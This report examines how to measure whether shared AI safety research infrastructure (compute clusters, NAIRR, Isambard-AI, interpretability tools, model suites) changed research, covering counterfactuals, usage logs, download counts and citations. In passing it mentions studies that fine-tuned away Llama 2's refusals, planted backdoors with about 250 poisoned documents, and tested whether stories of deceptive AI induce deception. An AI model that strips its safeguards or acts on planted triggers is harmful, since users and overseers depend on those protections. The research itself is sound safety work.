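# Measuring what public and philanthropic AI safety research infrastructure has changed

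## The infrastructure and what it would mean for it to have changed research

AI safety researchers study how AI systems might cause harm, through accident, misuse or loss of human control, and how people can prevent it. Much of this work needs computing equipment. To learn why a language model (a system trained on text to produce text) sometimes follows harmful instructions, researchers have to run the model many times, and may have to retrain it or examine its internal workings. This requires processors called GPUs and engineers to set up and maintain them, both of which are expensive. Large AI companies have plenty of both, but most university groups and nonprofits don't, and governments and philanthropies have begun to pay for resources that many such groups can share.

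Research infrastructure is the general term for a shared resource of this kind. *Assessing and tracing the outcomes and impact of research infrastructures* (Mayernik, Hart and colleagues, 2016) applies the term to any input to or foundation for scholarly research, including data sets, software packages, computational models and computing facilities. It reviews several decades of attempts to trace what such resources achieve. Funders of AI safety infrastructure now face the same problem. They can usually find out whether researchers used a resource, but they want to know whether it changed the research.

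### What the resources are and who pays

A compute program gives researchers processor time free or below cost, usually by application. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, runs one for projects on the safety of machine learning systems, with a cluster of 256 A100 GPUs and staff to support users. The cluster opened in February 2023, according to an update CAIS posted late that year. Philanthropic grants helped pay for CAIS's work in this period: $5.16 million in Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022), $4.03 million in Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023), and a final $1.87 million that Open Philanthropy (2023) described as an exit grant, enough for roughly a year of operations. All three were for general support, so they don't show how much the cluster cost.

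The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot is a much larger American program, open to all AI research, not only safety. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) leads it, and federal agencies and companies supply the resources. Government Executive (2026) lists NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft among the partners at the launch in January 2024. NSF is now turning the pilot into a permanent program, and the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) has a five-year, $35 million NSF award to run its operations centre. Britain's nearest equivalent is Isambard-AI, a government-funded supercomputer at the University of Bristol. Researchers can apply for time on it for many purposes, including safety research.

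Software tools cost less and are used more widely. TransformerLens is a free library for interpretability, the branch of research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Interpretability researcher Neel Nanda started it, and much of what has gone into it is contributors' time, so it is hard to say who funds it. Inspect is a free framework for writing and running tests of what AI models can do and how they behave. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, develops it with public money.

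The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) hosts large open models on its own machines, and researchers run experiments on them remotely. NDIF's *The Fabric* contrasts this with a commercial chatbot service, whose customers can send and receive text but cannot observe or alter the computation in between. NDIF's users can do both at every step of the computation, using a library called NNsight. An ordinary cluster assigns machines to whole jobs, whereas many NDIF users share one loaded model, and a single experiment may take a fraction of a second. Northeastern University built the service with the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, and NSF pays for the computing. Anyone may run NNsight on their own hardware, but the NSF-funded machines are for people with a US affiliation or a US collaborator.

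Finally, model suites are families of openly released models built for controlled comparisons. Pythia, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, matters most here. It has 16 language models, each with 154 checkpoints (saved stages of training), so researchers can watch a behaviour appear as training proceeds or as models get larger. A company, Stability AI, provided the computing time for training, so Pythia is philanthropic only in a loose sense.

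### From provision to safer practice

A funder of any of these resources is relying on a chain of events. The funder provides the resource, researchers use it to produce research output (papers, data, code), the output adds to knowledge, and somebody who builds, deploys or regulates AI acts more safely because of that knowledge.

One paper from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) cluster illustrates the chain from infrastructure to output, knowledge and practice. Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish used GPUs provided by CAIS to study Llama 2, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download and modify. Their paper is the output. The knowledge is that, for a few hundred dollars, a user can retrain the model until it refuses fewer than 1% of harmful instructions. On practice, CAIS reports that the work came up in the US Congress during Senator Schumer's AI Insight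 Forum discussions. Most papers don't get that far, but a mention in Congress still falls short of a developer or legislator doing anything differently.

OECD's *Reference Framework for Assessing the Scientific and Socio-Economic Impact of Research Infrastructures* (2019) has a similar sequence, from inputs through activities and outputs to impacts. It also usefully distinguishes performance, meaning the efficient use of resources, from impact, meaning the transformative effect of the infrastructure. A cluster that is busy day and night performs well, but it may have had almost no impact if its users would have found the same GPUs elsewhere. Monitoring usually means tracking performance while a facility operates, and *Monitoring and Impact Assessment in Research Infrastructures* (2024) separates it from a later "ex-post" assessment of whether the facility met its objectives.

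Most of what facilities collect is closer to monitoring. The 25 core indicators in the OECD framework include the numbers of scientific users, citations and publications in high-impact journals. The expert group behind the framework picked the indicators largely because many facilities already had the data, and it admits that they are imperfect proxies. They also all count what happened with the facility in place. Each kind of evidence therefore raises two questions: how far along the chain does it reach, and does it include any comparison with a world without the resource?

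| Kind of evidence | Link in the chain | Comparison with a world without the resource |
|---|---|---|
| Usage records | Use | None |
| Papers that cite or acknowledge the resource | Research output | None |
| User surveys | Use and output | The users' own guesses |
| Comparisons across the literature | Output, including its topics and methods | Partial: users against non-users, or later against earlier |
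| Natural experiments and randomised access | Mostly output | Yes, as an average over groups |
| Case histories | Output to knowledge, occasionally practice | Reconstructed for a single case |
| Estimates of value | Potentially the whole chain, in money | Assumed, or taken from another kind of evidence |

The best comparisons concern papers, which are in the middle of the chain from infrastructure to safer practice. Many funders ultimately want safer practice, but the evidence on it is mostly narrative.

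### Five things that might change

"Changed research" is ambiguous, and people who argue about a resource's effect are sometimes arguing about different changes. At least five are possible.

Most obviously, infrastructure can change how much research gets done. It can also change how fast. The two are easy to confuse, because a resource that brings every project forward by six months will raise the number of papers in its first year even if the same papers would all have appeared eventually without it. Whether six months matters depends on the research question. For a result about a model that developers are about to release, most of the value could come from having it six months earlier.

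A resource can also change which questions people work on. Pythia's checkpoints make it easier to study how a behaviour develops during training, so one would expect more such studies, and perhaps fewer on questions that need a different kind of model. A resource can change who does the work, too. The Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* describes the application as primarily for professors because capacity is limited, and NDIF also restricts access by affiliation. A program could bring in people whom cost had shut out, or concentrate the work among those already well placed, without changing the total number of papers. Finally, a resource can change how good the research is, because a team with more GPUs can repeat an experiment on larger models or run it enough times to check whether the first result was luck.

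Statements about impact tend not to distinguish these effects. In the 2023 CAIS user survey, some labs reported that their project would not have been possible "in its current scope" without the cluster, and others that the cluster had sped them up. The first answer could mean that without the cluster the project would not have happened, would have been smaller, or would have addressed a different question. NSF similarly says the NAIRR pilot enabled work that "may have been difficult or impossible to pursue". Unlike impossible work, difficult work would still have happened without the pilot, but later or at greater cost, and a count of papers would include it either way.

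### The effect as a difference

Whichever change is at issue, the effect of a resource is the outcome with it minus the outcome without it. In the notation that statisticians use, Y(1) is the outcome if the resource is available, Y(0) is the outcome if it is not, and the effect is

Y(1) − Y(0).

Y might be the number of papers a lab publishes in two years, the months to a result, or the share of papers on some question. For a lab that had access, we can observe Y(1). We cannot observe the counterfactual Y(0), which is what would have happened had the resource not existed or not been granted, because the same lab cannot both have and lack the cluster in the same two years. For a lab that CAIS turned away, we can observe Y(0) but not Y(1). More thorough records of the observed outcome do not supply the missing one, so every evaluation method is a way of estimating it.

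Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten papers used a cluster. Six would have appeared anyway, on rented GPUs or a colleague's machine. The other four are the additionality, the part of the observed research that would not have happened, or not as soon or as well, without the resource. Suppose also that researchers dropped two other projects, each of which would have produced a paper, for work that the cluster made easier. This lost research is called displacement.

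With the cluster there are 10 papers. Without it there would have been the 6 plus the 2, which is 8. So

Y(1) − Y(0) = 10 − 8 = 2.

The net change is two papers, a fifth of the ten on the cluster's publication list. A careful survey of users might reduce the count from ten to four. Reducing it further to two is harder because the dropped projects produced no papers to acknowledge the cluster. The net count also isn't enough to judge whether the cluster was worthwhile. The four new papers may be much better than the two lost ones, or worse, and some of the other six may have come out sooner or used larger models than they otherwise could.

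The answer also depends on what "without" means. Y(0) is 8 if the funder would have kept the money, but funders usually spend it on something else. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025) records $2.59 million over three years for one professor's lab to buy its own computing. If grants of that sort would have produced eleven papers for the price of the shared cluster, then the cluster added two papers compared with spending nothing but produced one fewer than the alternative. For software, the alternative may come from other researchers. If TransformerLens had never existed, someone might well have written a similar library a year later, and the original's effect would then mainly be that researchers had such a library a year earlier.

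### Why users and non-users are poor stand-ins

The obvious way to fill in the missing Y(0) is to look at researchers who did not use the resource. Say that labs with access average five papers and labs without it average three. (These numbers are invented too.) The gap of two equals the effect of access only if both groups would have done equally well without it. If the first group would have averaged four papers regardless, the effect is one, and the remaining one is a selection effect: a difference between users and non-users that existed before the resource was used. In general,

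gap between users and non-users = average effect on the users + (users' average Y(0) − non-users' average Y(0)).

The last term is probably large for compute programs, because their application processes are meant to select promising researchers. According to the Center for AI Safety's *New Project Approval Form*, approval depends on the strength of the proposal and on the team's earlier output while using the cluster. Publishing therefore helps teams keep their access, so part of any link between access and publication reflects the effect of publication on access. The centre's page on the cluster also limits new outside applications to researchers who hold AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. Those researchers have already been selected in one competition, and the grant itself will raise their output regardless of the cluster's effect.

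This is a sensible way to ration GPUs, and an evaluator can sometimes use it, for instance by comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. Anyone can download free software such as TransformerLens or Inspect, so there are no refused applicants to compare with users, and the people who choose not to use it probably differ from those who do.

### Difficulties known from other fields

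Evaluators of telescopes, biobanks and hospital research centres met most of these problems well before anyone built a cluster for AI safety. Some come from poor record-keeping. Authors have long cited the equipment and software they used inconsistently. Mayernik and Maull (2017), in *Assessing the uptake of persistent identifiers by research infrastructure users*, found in four case studies that references to such resources were increasing, but unevenly. Funding records are also patchy. British universities submitted thousands of case studies of their research's impact to a national assessment in 2021, and *Gaining insights into a funding portfolio through publication tracking* reports that they were inconsistent in filling in the optional field for who had funded the work.

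Better records would not solve the problem of shared credit. Zakaria, Grant and Luff (2021) point out in *Fundamental challenges in assessing the impact of research infrastructure* that most outputs credited to infrastructure are also credited to project grants. It may be true that both helped. Attribution is a stronger claim, because it assigns one resource a specific share of the outcome. If a paper needed all of its inputs, there may be no correct share to assign.

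Zakaria and colleagues complain more broadly that evaluators treat infrastructure as a "pipeline" when it is a "platform". In a pipeline, one grant leads to one paper, which leads to one change in practice. A platform supports many projects at once, works alongside other platforms, and builds on what earlier projects produced. Their example is the Oxford COVID-19 vaccine, which was developed so quickly because a publicly funded centre already had a team working on human coronavirus vaccines. They think it highly unlikely that the work would have gone as fast without the existing infrastructure, but concede that traditional methods could hardly establish this. The claim is plausible, but it is a judgment about one extraordinary event, and two of the three authors worked for the body that funded the centre.

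The complaint does apply to the chain from provision to practice set out above, which is a pipeline. In practice, output also feeds back into provision, as when researchers who use TransformerLens devise new techniques and contributors build some of them into the library. The chain is still useful for sorting evidence, as long as nobody takes it for a description of how research proceeds. Zakaria and colleagues suggest trying "realist" evaluation, which asks what works for whom and in what circumstances. They acknowledge that their search was unsystematic, but it found no examples for research infrastructure, and they don't claim to know that the approach would work. It could well explain how a resource comes to matter, but it would not by itself supply the missing Y(0).

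The effects of research are also hard to measure because they can take years to appear. Zakaria and colleagues cite a figure of about 17 years for medical research to reach patients, compared with funding cycles that typically last five. AI safety papers come out much faster, and CAIS could list papers within a year of opening its cluster. It is less clear how long the steps after publication take, and an early evaluation will tend to find papers because they are what exists by then.

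The last difficulty is that the same resource helps some users more than others. The European Social Survey, a free dataset on attitudes across the continent, gets little classroom use in some countries because teachers there already have good national surveys, so low use there shouldn't be counted as failure. Similarly, a research group with an industry partner may hardly notice a free GPU cluster, while a group with a single workstation may need it to pursue a whole line of research. Y(0), the outcome without the resource, differs between these groups, so the average effect of a compute program depends on which kind it admits.

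## Usage records: accounts, computing hours and downloads

Usage records are usually the first evidence a funder gets, because computers produce most of them without anyone having to survey users. A computing cluster logs every job it runs, and a website that distributes software logs every request for a file. Announcements about research infrastructure nearly always quote total users, projects or downloads. The meaning of each total depends on which event it counts, and readers would often guess the wrong one.

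| Record | What adds one to the count | Easy mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Somebody registers, or a project leader adds them | Including people who never ran anything |
| Active users | A person submits at least one job in the period | Treating one test run like a year of work |
| GPU hours | A job holds one GPU for one hour | Assuming that the GPU was busy |
| Requests to a hosted model | A user's program sends one task | Reading requests as experiments |
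| Package downloads | A machine fetches a copy of the software | Reading machines as people |
| Model downloads | A machine asks for one particular small file | Reading requests as new users |
| GitHub stars | An account clicks a button | Reading approval, or a bookmark, as use |

The job scheduler, the program that decides whose work runs next and on which machines, records GPU hours. If a researcher reserves eight GPUs for three hours, it counts 24 GPU hours, even if a mistake in the code leaves seven of them idle. A GPU hour on one cluster also isn't the same amount of computing as a GPU hour on one with newer processors.

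Requests to a hosted model are harder to interpret. On NDIF, one study might use thousands of brief requests, each changing a single internal value, while another might make the same changes in one request. NDIF can also count people, because users need an account, but it has no account records for those who run its NNsight library on their own hardware.

### ACCESS, a mature system

ACCESS is an NSF program that gives American researchers time on supercomputers at US universities. Its measurement team holds job records going back to 2004. *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage* (White, DeLeon and colleagues, 2024) uses these records to describe the program's first 16 months, September 2022 to December 2023, alongside a ten-year history that includes its predecessor, XSEDE. Each computing centre sends the team its scheduler logs. The team combines them with the awards database,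 logs from cloud machines and, where a centre supplies them, measurements of how each job performed on the hardware.

The machines differ a great deal, so White and colleagues convert all usage to a common unit. One credit is one hour of an ordinary processor on Expanse, a machine in San Diego, and each centre sets an exchange rate between that credit and its own hours. Centres can also vary the rate to manage demand, but White and colleagues use the fixed base rate so that a temporary cut doesn't look like a fall in use. Few other programs publish anything this careful. Even so, total credits have risen roughly in a straight line for ten years, which White and colleagues attribute to better hardware but a funder could easily mistake for growth in research.

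ACCESS calls a user active if they have submitted at least one job, a low threshold that excludes only accounts that never ran anything. About 11,500 people met it in the 16 months, and most of them submitted fewer than 50 jobs. Roughly 10% of users submitted about 90% of the jobs and consumed about 90% of the credits. Total hours therefore mainly reflect the work of some 1,150 people, even though the other 10,000 make up most of the user count. If all of those 10,000 had lost access, total hours would have fallen by only about a tenth, but the size of that drop doesn't show which group's research depended more on having access.

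The count of users can also vary several-fold depending on who is included. Many scientists reach ACCESS through gateways, websites that run a standard analysis for people in one field, such as predicting the structure of a protein. The scheduler records all of a gateway's jobs under one shared account, so user numbers have to come from the gateway's operators. They reported 35,185 users, three times the number who submitted jobs directly, but these users accounted for only 3% of the credits. ACCESS therefore had 11,500 users if only direct users are counted, or about 46,700 if gateway users are included, and the average direct user consumed roughly a hundred times as many credits as the average gateway user. The larger total is rough because 13 of the 25 gateways had no reported user numbers and a person who used two gateways counts twice.

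The number of users can rise without more groups doing research. The number of people submitting jobs grew steadily over the ten years, but the number of principal investigators, the senior researchers who hold the awards, stayed flat. White and colleagues think that groups may have grown and that professors may have handed more of the computing to their graduate students. The ratio of awards to investigators rose after 2022, but the rules had changed. XSEDE allowed each investigator one award of each type, whereas ACCESS allows several. Readers of a "projects supported" series therefore need to know whether the definition of a project stayed the same.

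### What NAIRR and Isambard-AI report

The two large public programs that AI safety researchers can use publish much less usage data than ACCESS does. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that the American pilot has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students since 2024, across all 50 states, Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico. A later NSF announcement reports over 800 research projects. The team and project counts can't be compared to measure growth, because one team can have more than one project. "Supported" is also vague, since the 6,000 could include both a student who used a GPU once in a class and one who spent a year training models.

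NAIRR relies on each of its computing providers to collect usage information and share it centrally, according to a copy of its call for proposals on the grants website Granted AI. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* reports that 27 of the 35 first-round projects got time on NSF-funded systems, including Delta in Illinois. Delta also takes ACCESS jobs, and NDIF runs on it. Programs can therefore overlap, and adding up the users that each one claims would count some people two or three times.

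NDIF also shows how a count of projects can leave out most of the people involved. NSF features it as one of the projects that NAIRR has helped. It is one of 800 projects on NAIRR's list, but it is meant to serve many other researchers, much as an ACCESS gateway does. Its contribution to safety research could be much larger than that single entry suggests, or much smaller if few people run experiments on it.

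The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* reports around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in the first year of Isambard-AI, which cost £225 million. The university's write-up of an anniversary podcast, *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*, gives "close to 4,000 users". The small difference may only reflect a different date or rounding. Both are publicity figures without the definitions that ACCESS provides. The university doesn't say, for instance, whether someone must have run a job to count as a user.

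Project counts are even less informative about how the machine's time was divided. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes one project that mapped air pollution using eight GPUs for two days, or 384 GPU hours. Another project, building language models for Welsh, Cornish and other British languages, had used more than half a million GPU hours, over 1,300 times as much. The university's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* reports that almost 60 projects shared around 100,000 GPU hours on the machine's smaller first phase in early 2025, about a fifth of what the language-model project later used.

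### How much of the use is safety research

Neither program's headline figures include a share for AI safety, and one can't be calculated from scheduler records. White and colleagues faced a similar but easier problem when they tried to estimate how much of ACCESS's growth came from AI. They inferred that AI was the likely cause because GPU jobs written in Python, the language most AI researchers use, were growing fast, though their GPU data for these jobs came from a single machine in Pittsburgh. The inference is reasonable, but the same method can't identify safety work, because retraining a model to refuse harmful requests looks the same in a job log as retraining it to comply with them.

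Somebody therefore has to classify the projects, and the result depends heavily on how they do it. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that NAIRR's first call asked for projects advancing "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". If the theme of the call decides the classification, all 35 projects in the first round were safety work. But they included mapping permafrost and identifying agricultural pests as well as research on the safety of language models (Dillon, 2024, *National AI Researchers Have the Chance to Access San Diego Supercomputer*). Few people would call a pest classifier AI safety research, even though it may well be trustworthy.

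The projects that a program chooses to advertise aren't a much better guide to the share that concern safety. NSF's two-year summary describes five, two of which bear on safety (NDIF and a study of whether attackers can make AI coding assistants insert malicious code). Bristol describes ten and labels two of them "AI security". One tested how many malicious documents it takes to plant a hidden vulnerability in a language model (about 250, across a wide range of model sizes). The other tested whether stories about deceptive AI in the training data make a model behave deceptively, which many researchers would file under safety rather than security. The UK AI Security Institute took part in both. Press offices selected these projects as worth writing about, so two in five and two in ten aren't reliable estimates of the share among 800 or 1,000 projects.

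Reading a random sample of projects would be much better, and it has been feasible for ordinary grants. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* reviewed a sample of NSF grants from 2018 to 2022 and estimated that about 10–15% of annual AI funding went to trustworthy AI, including interpretability, robustness (whether a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or hostile), privacy and fairness. Robustness received about 6% and interpretability about 2%, so the share spent on safety is about 2% if only interpretability counts, 8% if robustness counts too, and 10–15% if all trustworthy AI counts.

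Those are shares of money from before NAIRR existed, and applying them to NAIRR's projects or GPU hours would be a guess. A better estimate shouldn't be hard to make. According to the copy of the call on Granted AI, NAIRR posts the title and abstract of every supported project. Two people could classify the projects independently under a stated definition, check how often they agreed, and add each project's GPU hours if the providers released them. The share of projects might differ considerably from the share of hours because projects vary so much in size.

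Access rules also affect safety projects' share of computing hours before anyone applies. Isambard-AI's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three routes: up to 10,000 GPU hours for researchers, up to 20,000 for small companies, and between 50,000 and 1.4 million through an open call. The open call's priority areas include materials, nuclear fusion and medical research, but AI safety isn't named. If safety projects used few hours on Isambard-AI, one reason may be that the largest awards were aimed at other fields.

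### Software packages

Downloads are the main usage record for software. TransformerLens, NNsight and Inspect are Python packages, and most people install them from the Python Package Index, a public site that logs each file it sends out. A machine can fetch a file without a person deciding to use it, so a research tool's download count can differ greatly from its number of users.

Automated testing is the main reason. Developers commonly arrange for a fresh virtual machine to start up whenever somebody changes their code, install everything the code needs, run the tests and shut down. Every run can download each package again. Take an interpretability library with 300 users, each of whom installs it twice a month, once on a laptop and once on a cluster. (The numbers are invented.) That makes 600 downloads. Now suppose that one other project depends on the library and tests every change on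 four versions of Python. With 20 changes a day over 22 working days, it adds

20 × 4 × 22 = 1,760 downloads.

The library's public download count for the month is 2,360, and one project's tests account for three-quarters of it. If that project starts testing on six versions of Python, its downloads rise to 2,640 and the total rises 37% to 3,240, with no new users. If the project then saves a local copy of the package between runs, the total falls towards 600, and an observer might conclude that researchers were abandoning the library.

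Other organisations keep complete copies of the package index, called mirrors, which also add to the total. Their software downloads every new release regardless of demand, so a library that publishes weekly collects more of these downloads than one that publishes twice a year.

Other habits lower the download count. A company may download a package once, check it for security problems and let hundreds of employees install it from an internal copy. A university may install it once for everyone on a shared cluster. A hundred engineers at one AI company could therefore add fewer downloads to the public log than one student's automated tests. This matters particularly for Inspect, because the users that the UK AI Security Institute would most like to know about include large AI developers and other governments, which tend to keep internal copies.

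Download counts for the three tools are therefore more useful as a series over time than as single numbers, but only if someone has investigated any jumps. Filtering out known mirrors helps. Counting the other public projects that list the package as a dependency also helps, because a developer has to choose to add it. That count misses private work, which is a serious gap for Inspect. Contributor counts have a similar weakness, since someone who wrote half of TransformerLens counts the same as someone who corrected a spelling mistake in its manual.

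### Model downloads

Most open models, including the Pythia suite, are available from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Because a model may consist of dozens of files, Hugging Face bases its public download count on requests for a small "query file", by default config.json, which describes the model's structure. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, every request for that file counts as a download, including HEAD requests, which ask for information about a file without fetching it. Common software for loading models sends such a request to check whether a saved copy is still current, so a researcher who downloaded a model once in January can add to its count all year by loading the saved copy.

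Hugging Face may not count a model download if the user fetches only the weights file and not config.json. For models in the GGUF format, which packs everything into one file, it counts every file in the repository, so copying a whole repository registers several downloads. For datasets, according to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, all files requested from one IP address within five minutes count as one download. A dataset and a model with 10,000 downloads each may therefore have had very different numbers of users.

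The definition has an odd consequence for Pythia. A researcher who loads all 154 checkpoints of all 16 models once makes at least

16 × 154 = 2,464

requests for configuration files. Another researcher who tries out the finished version of one model makes one. Pythia's count partly reflects how thoroughly a few people use the checkpoints. This is worth knowing, but it isn't a number of researchers.

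Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a better source of data, an export of anonymised logs with one line per request. A publisher can use these logs to separate HEAD requests from real transfers and estimate the number of distinct downloaders. The export is an extra on the company's Enterprise Plus plan. A funder who wanted good figures for a model suite could pay for it, and it would probably cost very little compared with training the models.

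### Stars

GitHub, the site where most developers share code, lets any account "star" a project. People do this to show appreciation or to bookmark the project, and they seldom remove the star when they stop using the software. The count therefore tends to rise even while use is falling. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed earlier research that found only a moderate correlation between stars and actual use.

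GitHub stars can also be bought. Hao He and colleagues searched GitHub's public record of activity from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred a single project and did almost nothing else, and for groups of at least 50 accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within the same 30-day windows. They found 6.0 million suspected fake stars. Because sellers' accounts also star popular projects as cover, they discarded projects for which only a small proportion of stars were suspect. This left 18,617 projects with apparent fake-star campaigns.

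He and colleagues stress that the method doesn't prove any individual case, but there is good reason to believe its overall results. It flagged 81% of the projects in a malware operation that other investigators had already exposed. About 90% of all the projects it flagged had since disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample.

Fake stars never made up more than about 1% of all stars in a month. They were much more concentrated among projects gaining attention. In July 2024, nearly 17% of projects that received 50 or more stars showed signs of a fake-star campaign. Most campaigns seem to have promoted malware, but AI was the largest category of legitimate software among the surviving projects that He and colleagues classified by hand. Many of these AI projects were code for academic papers or products from startups. The fake stars attracted real attention for less than two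 months.

None of this is evidence against any safety tool. He et al. avoid naming projects unless they are obviously malicious, and a library with a long record of outside contributions differs greatly from the typical case, which was active for less than ten days. For TransformerLens or Inspect, it matters more that people can star a tool without using it. The risk of bought stars would grow if funders began to award money by star count, because developers of new tools would then have a reason to buy them.

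### From use to effect

Usage records are good evidence of demand. Every call for time on Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed, and its director, Simon McIntosh-Smith, described the demand as "pent up". Researchers evidently want more free computing than Britain supplies. How much more is unclear, because applicants pay nothing and may request more than they need, expecting a cut. A team that applies three times before succeeding is also counted in all three rounds.

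Usage records can also show whom a program reaches, if the program collects the right details. White and colleagues broke down ten years of users by type of institution. About 71% came from universities in the top category for research activity, and they used about 77% of the credits. This breakdown would be useful to a funder that wanted to help poorly equipped colleges, because total usage doesn't show which kinds of institutions benefit. The number of states that NAIRR reaches is less informative, since one small project is enough to add a state.

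Idle capacity takes one more figure, the number of hours available. Isambard-AI has 5,448 GPUs, so in a year it could supply at most

5,448 × 8,760 ≈ 47.7 million GPU hours.

The university says that teams have logged "millions" of computing hours, but the machine could still be mostly idle or nearly full. Oversubscription measures applications rather than use, and a project can win an award and leave much of it unused. The scheduler's total would show how heavily the machine is used. If it were half idle while the funder was turning applicants away, the rules for awarding time would deserve attention before anyone bought more GPUs.

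Very low use of a cluster for safety projects is strong evidence that it changed safety research little, but high use is compatible with any effect, including none, because the work might have been done elsewhere. The study of malicious training documents on Isambard-AI was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, which has many GPUs of its own. Without Isambard-AI, Anthropic might have run the whole experiment on its own machines, or it might have had none to spare, and the study would have been smaller or never started. The GPU hours recorded on Isambard-AI would be the same in either case.

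## Papers that cite, acknowledge or use a resource

Papers show that something came of the work researchers did with a resource, while usage logs show only that they ran something. Funders like papers because each one is public, dated and carries its authors' names. But someone has to connect each paper to the resource, and the connection can be very loose. A paper adds one to a cluster's list whether the group ran every experiment there or only tested a script there one afternoon and did the real work elsewhere.

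The word "citations" also covers two different counts. For a software library or a model suite, evaluators count the papers that cite the resource itself. For a cluster, they usually list the papers its users wrote and add up the citations to those papers. A cluster's citation total is therefore a less direct measure, since people who cite a paper from the CAIS cluster may never have heard of the cluster.

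### Four kinds of link

A formal citation is an entry in a paper's reference list. Google Scholar and similar databases collect these entries automatically, so anyone can repeat the count for free. The count misses authors who used a tool without citing it and includes authors who cited the tool without using it. For example, a paper on language models may cite Pythia in a list of a dozen open models even though its authors ran none of them.

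Other authors only name the resource in the text, perhaps with a link in a footnote. Finding these mentions requires searching full texts, and some resource names have other meanings. PYTHIA is also a program that particle physicists have used for decades to simulate collisions, and "inspect" is an ordinary English verb. Someone has to remove the unrelated matches before the count is meaningful.

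An acknowledgement is usually what links a paper to the computing time it used. The Center for AI Safety asks users to include a sentence crediting the CAIS Compute Cluster with supporting the research. Citation databases don't count that sentence as a citation, so an evaluator has to search for its wording, and authors may shorten the sentence or forget to include it. Most AI conferences review papers anonymously, so authors leave the acknowledgements out of the version they submit. If they post that version online and never update it, a search for the acknowledgement won't find the paper. Authors who do include an acknowledgement rarely explain how much the cluster mattered.

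Finally, users can report their own papers, including ones that no search would find. Caltech's *Citing the Resnick High Performance Computing Center* asks researchers to email the centre when a paper comes out. The centre puts the list in its annual report and uses it to argue for new hardware. Users want new hardware too, so they have some reason to help. This can inflate the count even if everyone is honest, because neither side gains by leaving out a doubtful paper. But researchers who have moved to another university have little reason to report their papers.

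Chameleon, an American testbed for computer science experiments, combines these methods. Its team searches Scopus, Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar for citations and acknowledgements, and accepts reports from users whose papers don't mention the system. A staff member checks every paper for accuracy and duplicates. The team calls the result a "reliable lower bound for measuring system impact". It is probably a lower bound on the number of papers that used Chameleon, but not on impact, because some or all of those papers might have appeared without it.

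Some centres count each kind of link separately. CISL, the computing laboratory of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, reported 678 published works by university users of its supercomputers in its 2025 financial year and, separately, 509 articles or books that cited its datasets. Adding the two figures would double-count any work by a supercomputer user that also cited a dataset. CISL's data services also had 35,000 unique users, roughly 70 for every publication that cited a dataset. Most of those people may never have meant to publish anything, or many may have published without citing the data, and the totals are consistent with either explanation.

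### How often authors cite the software they use

In *Software in the scientific literature* (2016), James Howison and Julia Bullard measured how often biology articles formally cite the software they mention. They classified by hand every mention of software in a random sample of 90 articles. Only 31% to 43% of the mentions involved a formal citation, so an evaluator who searched only reference lists would have missed more than half of them.

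That doesn't necessarily mean missing more than half of the papers, because one article can mention several programs, or the same program several times. Howison and Bullard's percentages also leave out software that authors used but never mentioned. Biologists' habits may differ from those of AI researchers too, so it would be unwise to use these percentages to scale up the citation count of an interpretability library.

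Reading 90 articles by hand is slow, so later researchers have trained programs to do it. In *Understanding progress in software citation* (2022), Caifan Du, Johanna Cohoon and colleagues extracted software mentions from a large collection of coronavirus papers and then examined a sample themselves. They found that authors had become better at stating which version they used, but informal mentions were still very common and authors often didn't follow developers' citation requests. This is discouraging for AI safety tools, which depend heavily on such requests.

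Text mining can also separate use from passing mention. For *SoMeSci* (2021), David Schindler and colleagues labelled 3,756 software mentions in 1,367 biomedical articles, recording among other things whether the authors had used the software, created it or only alluded to it. A program trained on such labels can sort far more papers than a person could read. It would need testing on AI papers before anyone relied on it there, because "we compare with Pythia" could mean that the authors ran Pythia or copied a number from another paper's table.

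Citation habits also change over time, which Mayernik and colleagues connect to new policies at funding agencies and journals and to the growing emphasis on open science. If a quarter of a library's users cited it in 2023 and half do so in 2026, its annual citations double even if the number of users stays the same. Treating a rising citation count as rising use therefore assumes that the share of users who cite the library hasn't risen.

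### The CAIS cluster

The CAIS cluster admits only projects on the safety of machine learning, and its rules exclude work that mainly improves what models can do. Anyone who accepts CAIS's definition of safety therefore doesn't have to estimate what fraction of the cluster's papers concern it, which is one of the difficulties in assessing NAIRR and Isambard-AI. Some people may not accept the definition, since the cluster's public list includes one paper on using machine learning to detect Android malware and another on detecting vulnerabilities in source code, which many people would call computer security.

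CAIS has published two sets of totals, in its reviews of 2023 and 2024.

| Date | Researchers | Papers to date | Citations of those papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Around 200 | 32 | Not given |
| End of 2024 | Around 350 | 109 | Over 4,000 |

The Center for AI Safety (2023) also counted 63 projects in the first period, about twice the number of papers. The Center for AI Safety (2024) attributed 77 new papers to the following year. The two reviews agree exactly, since

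32 + 77 = 109.

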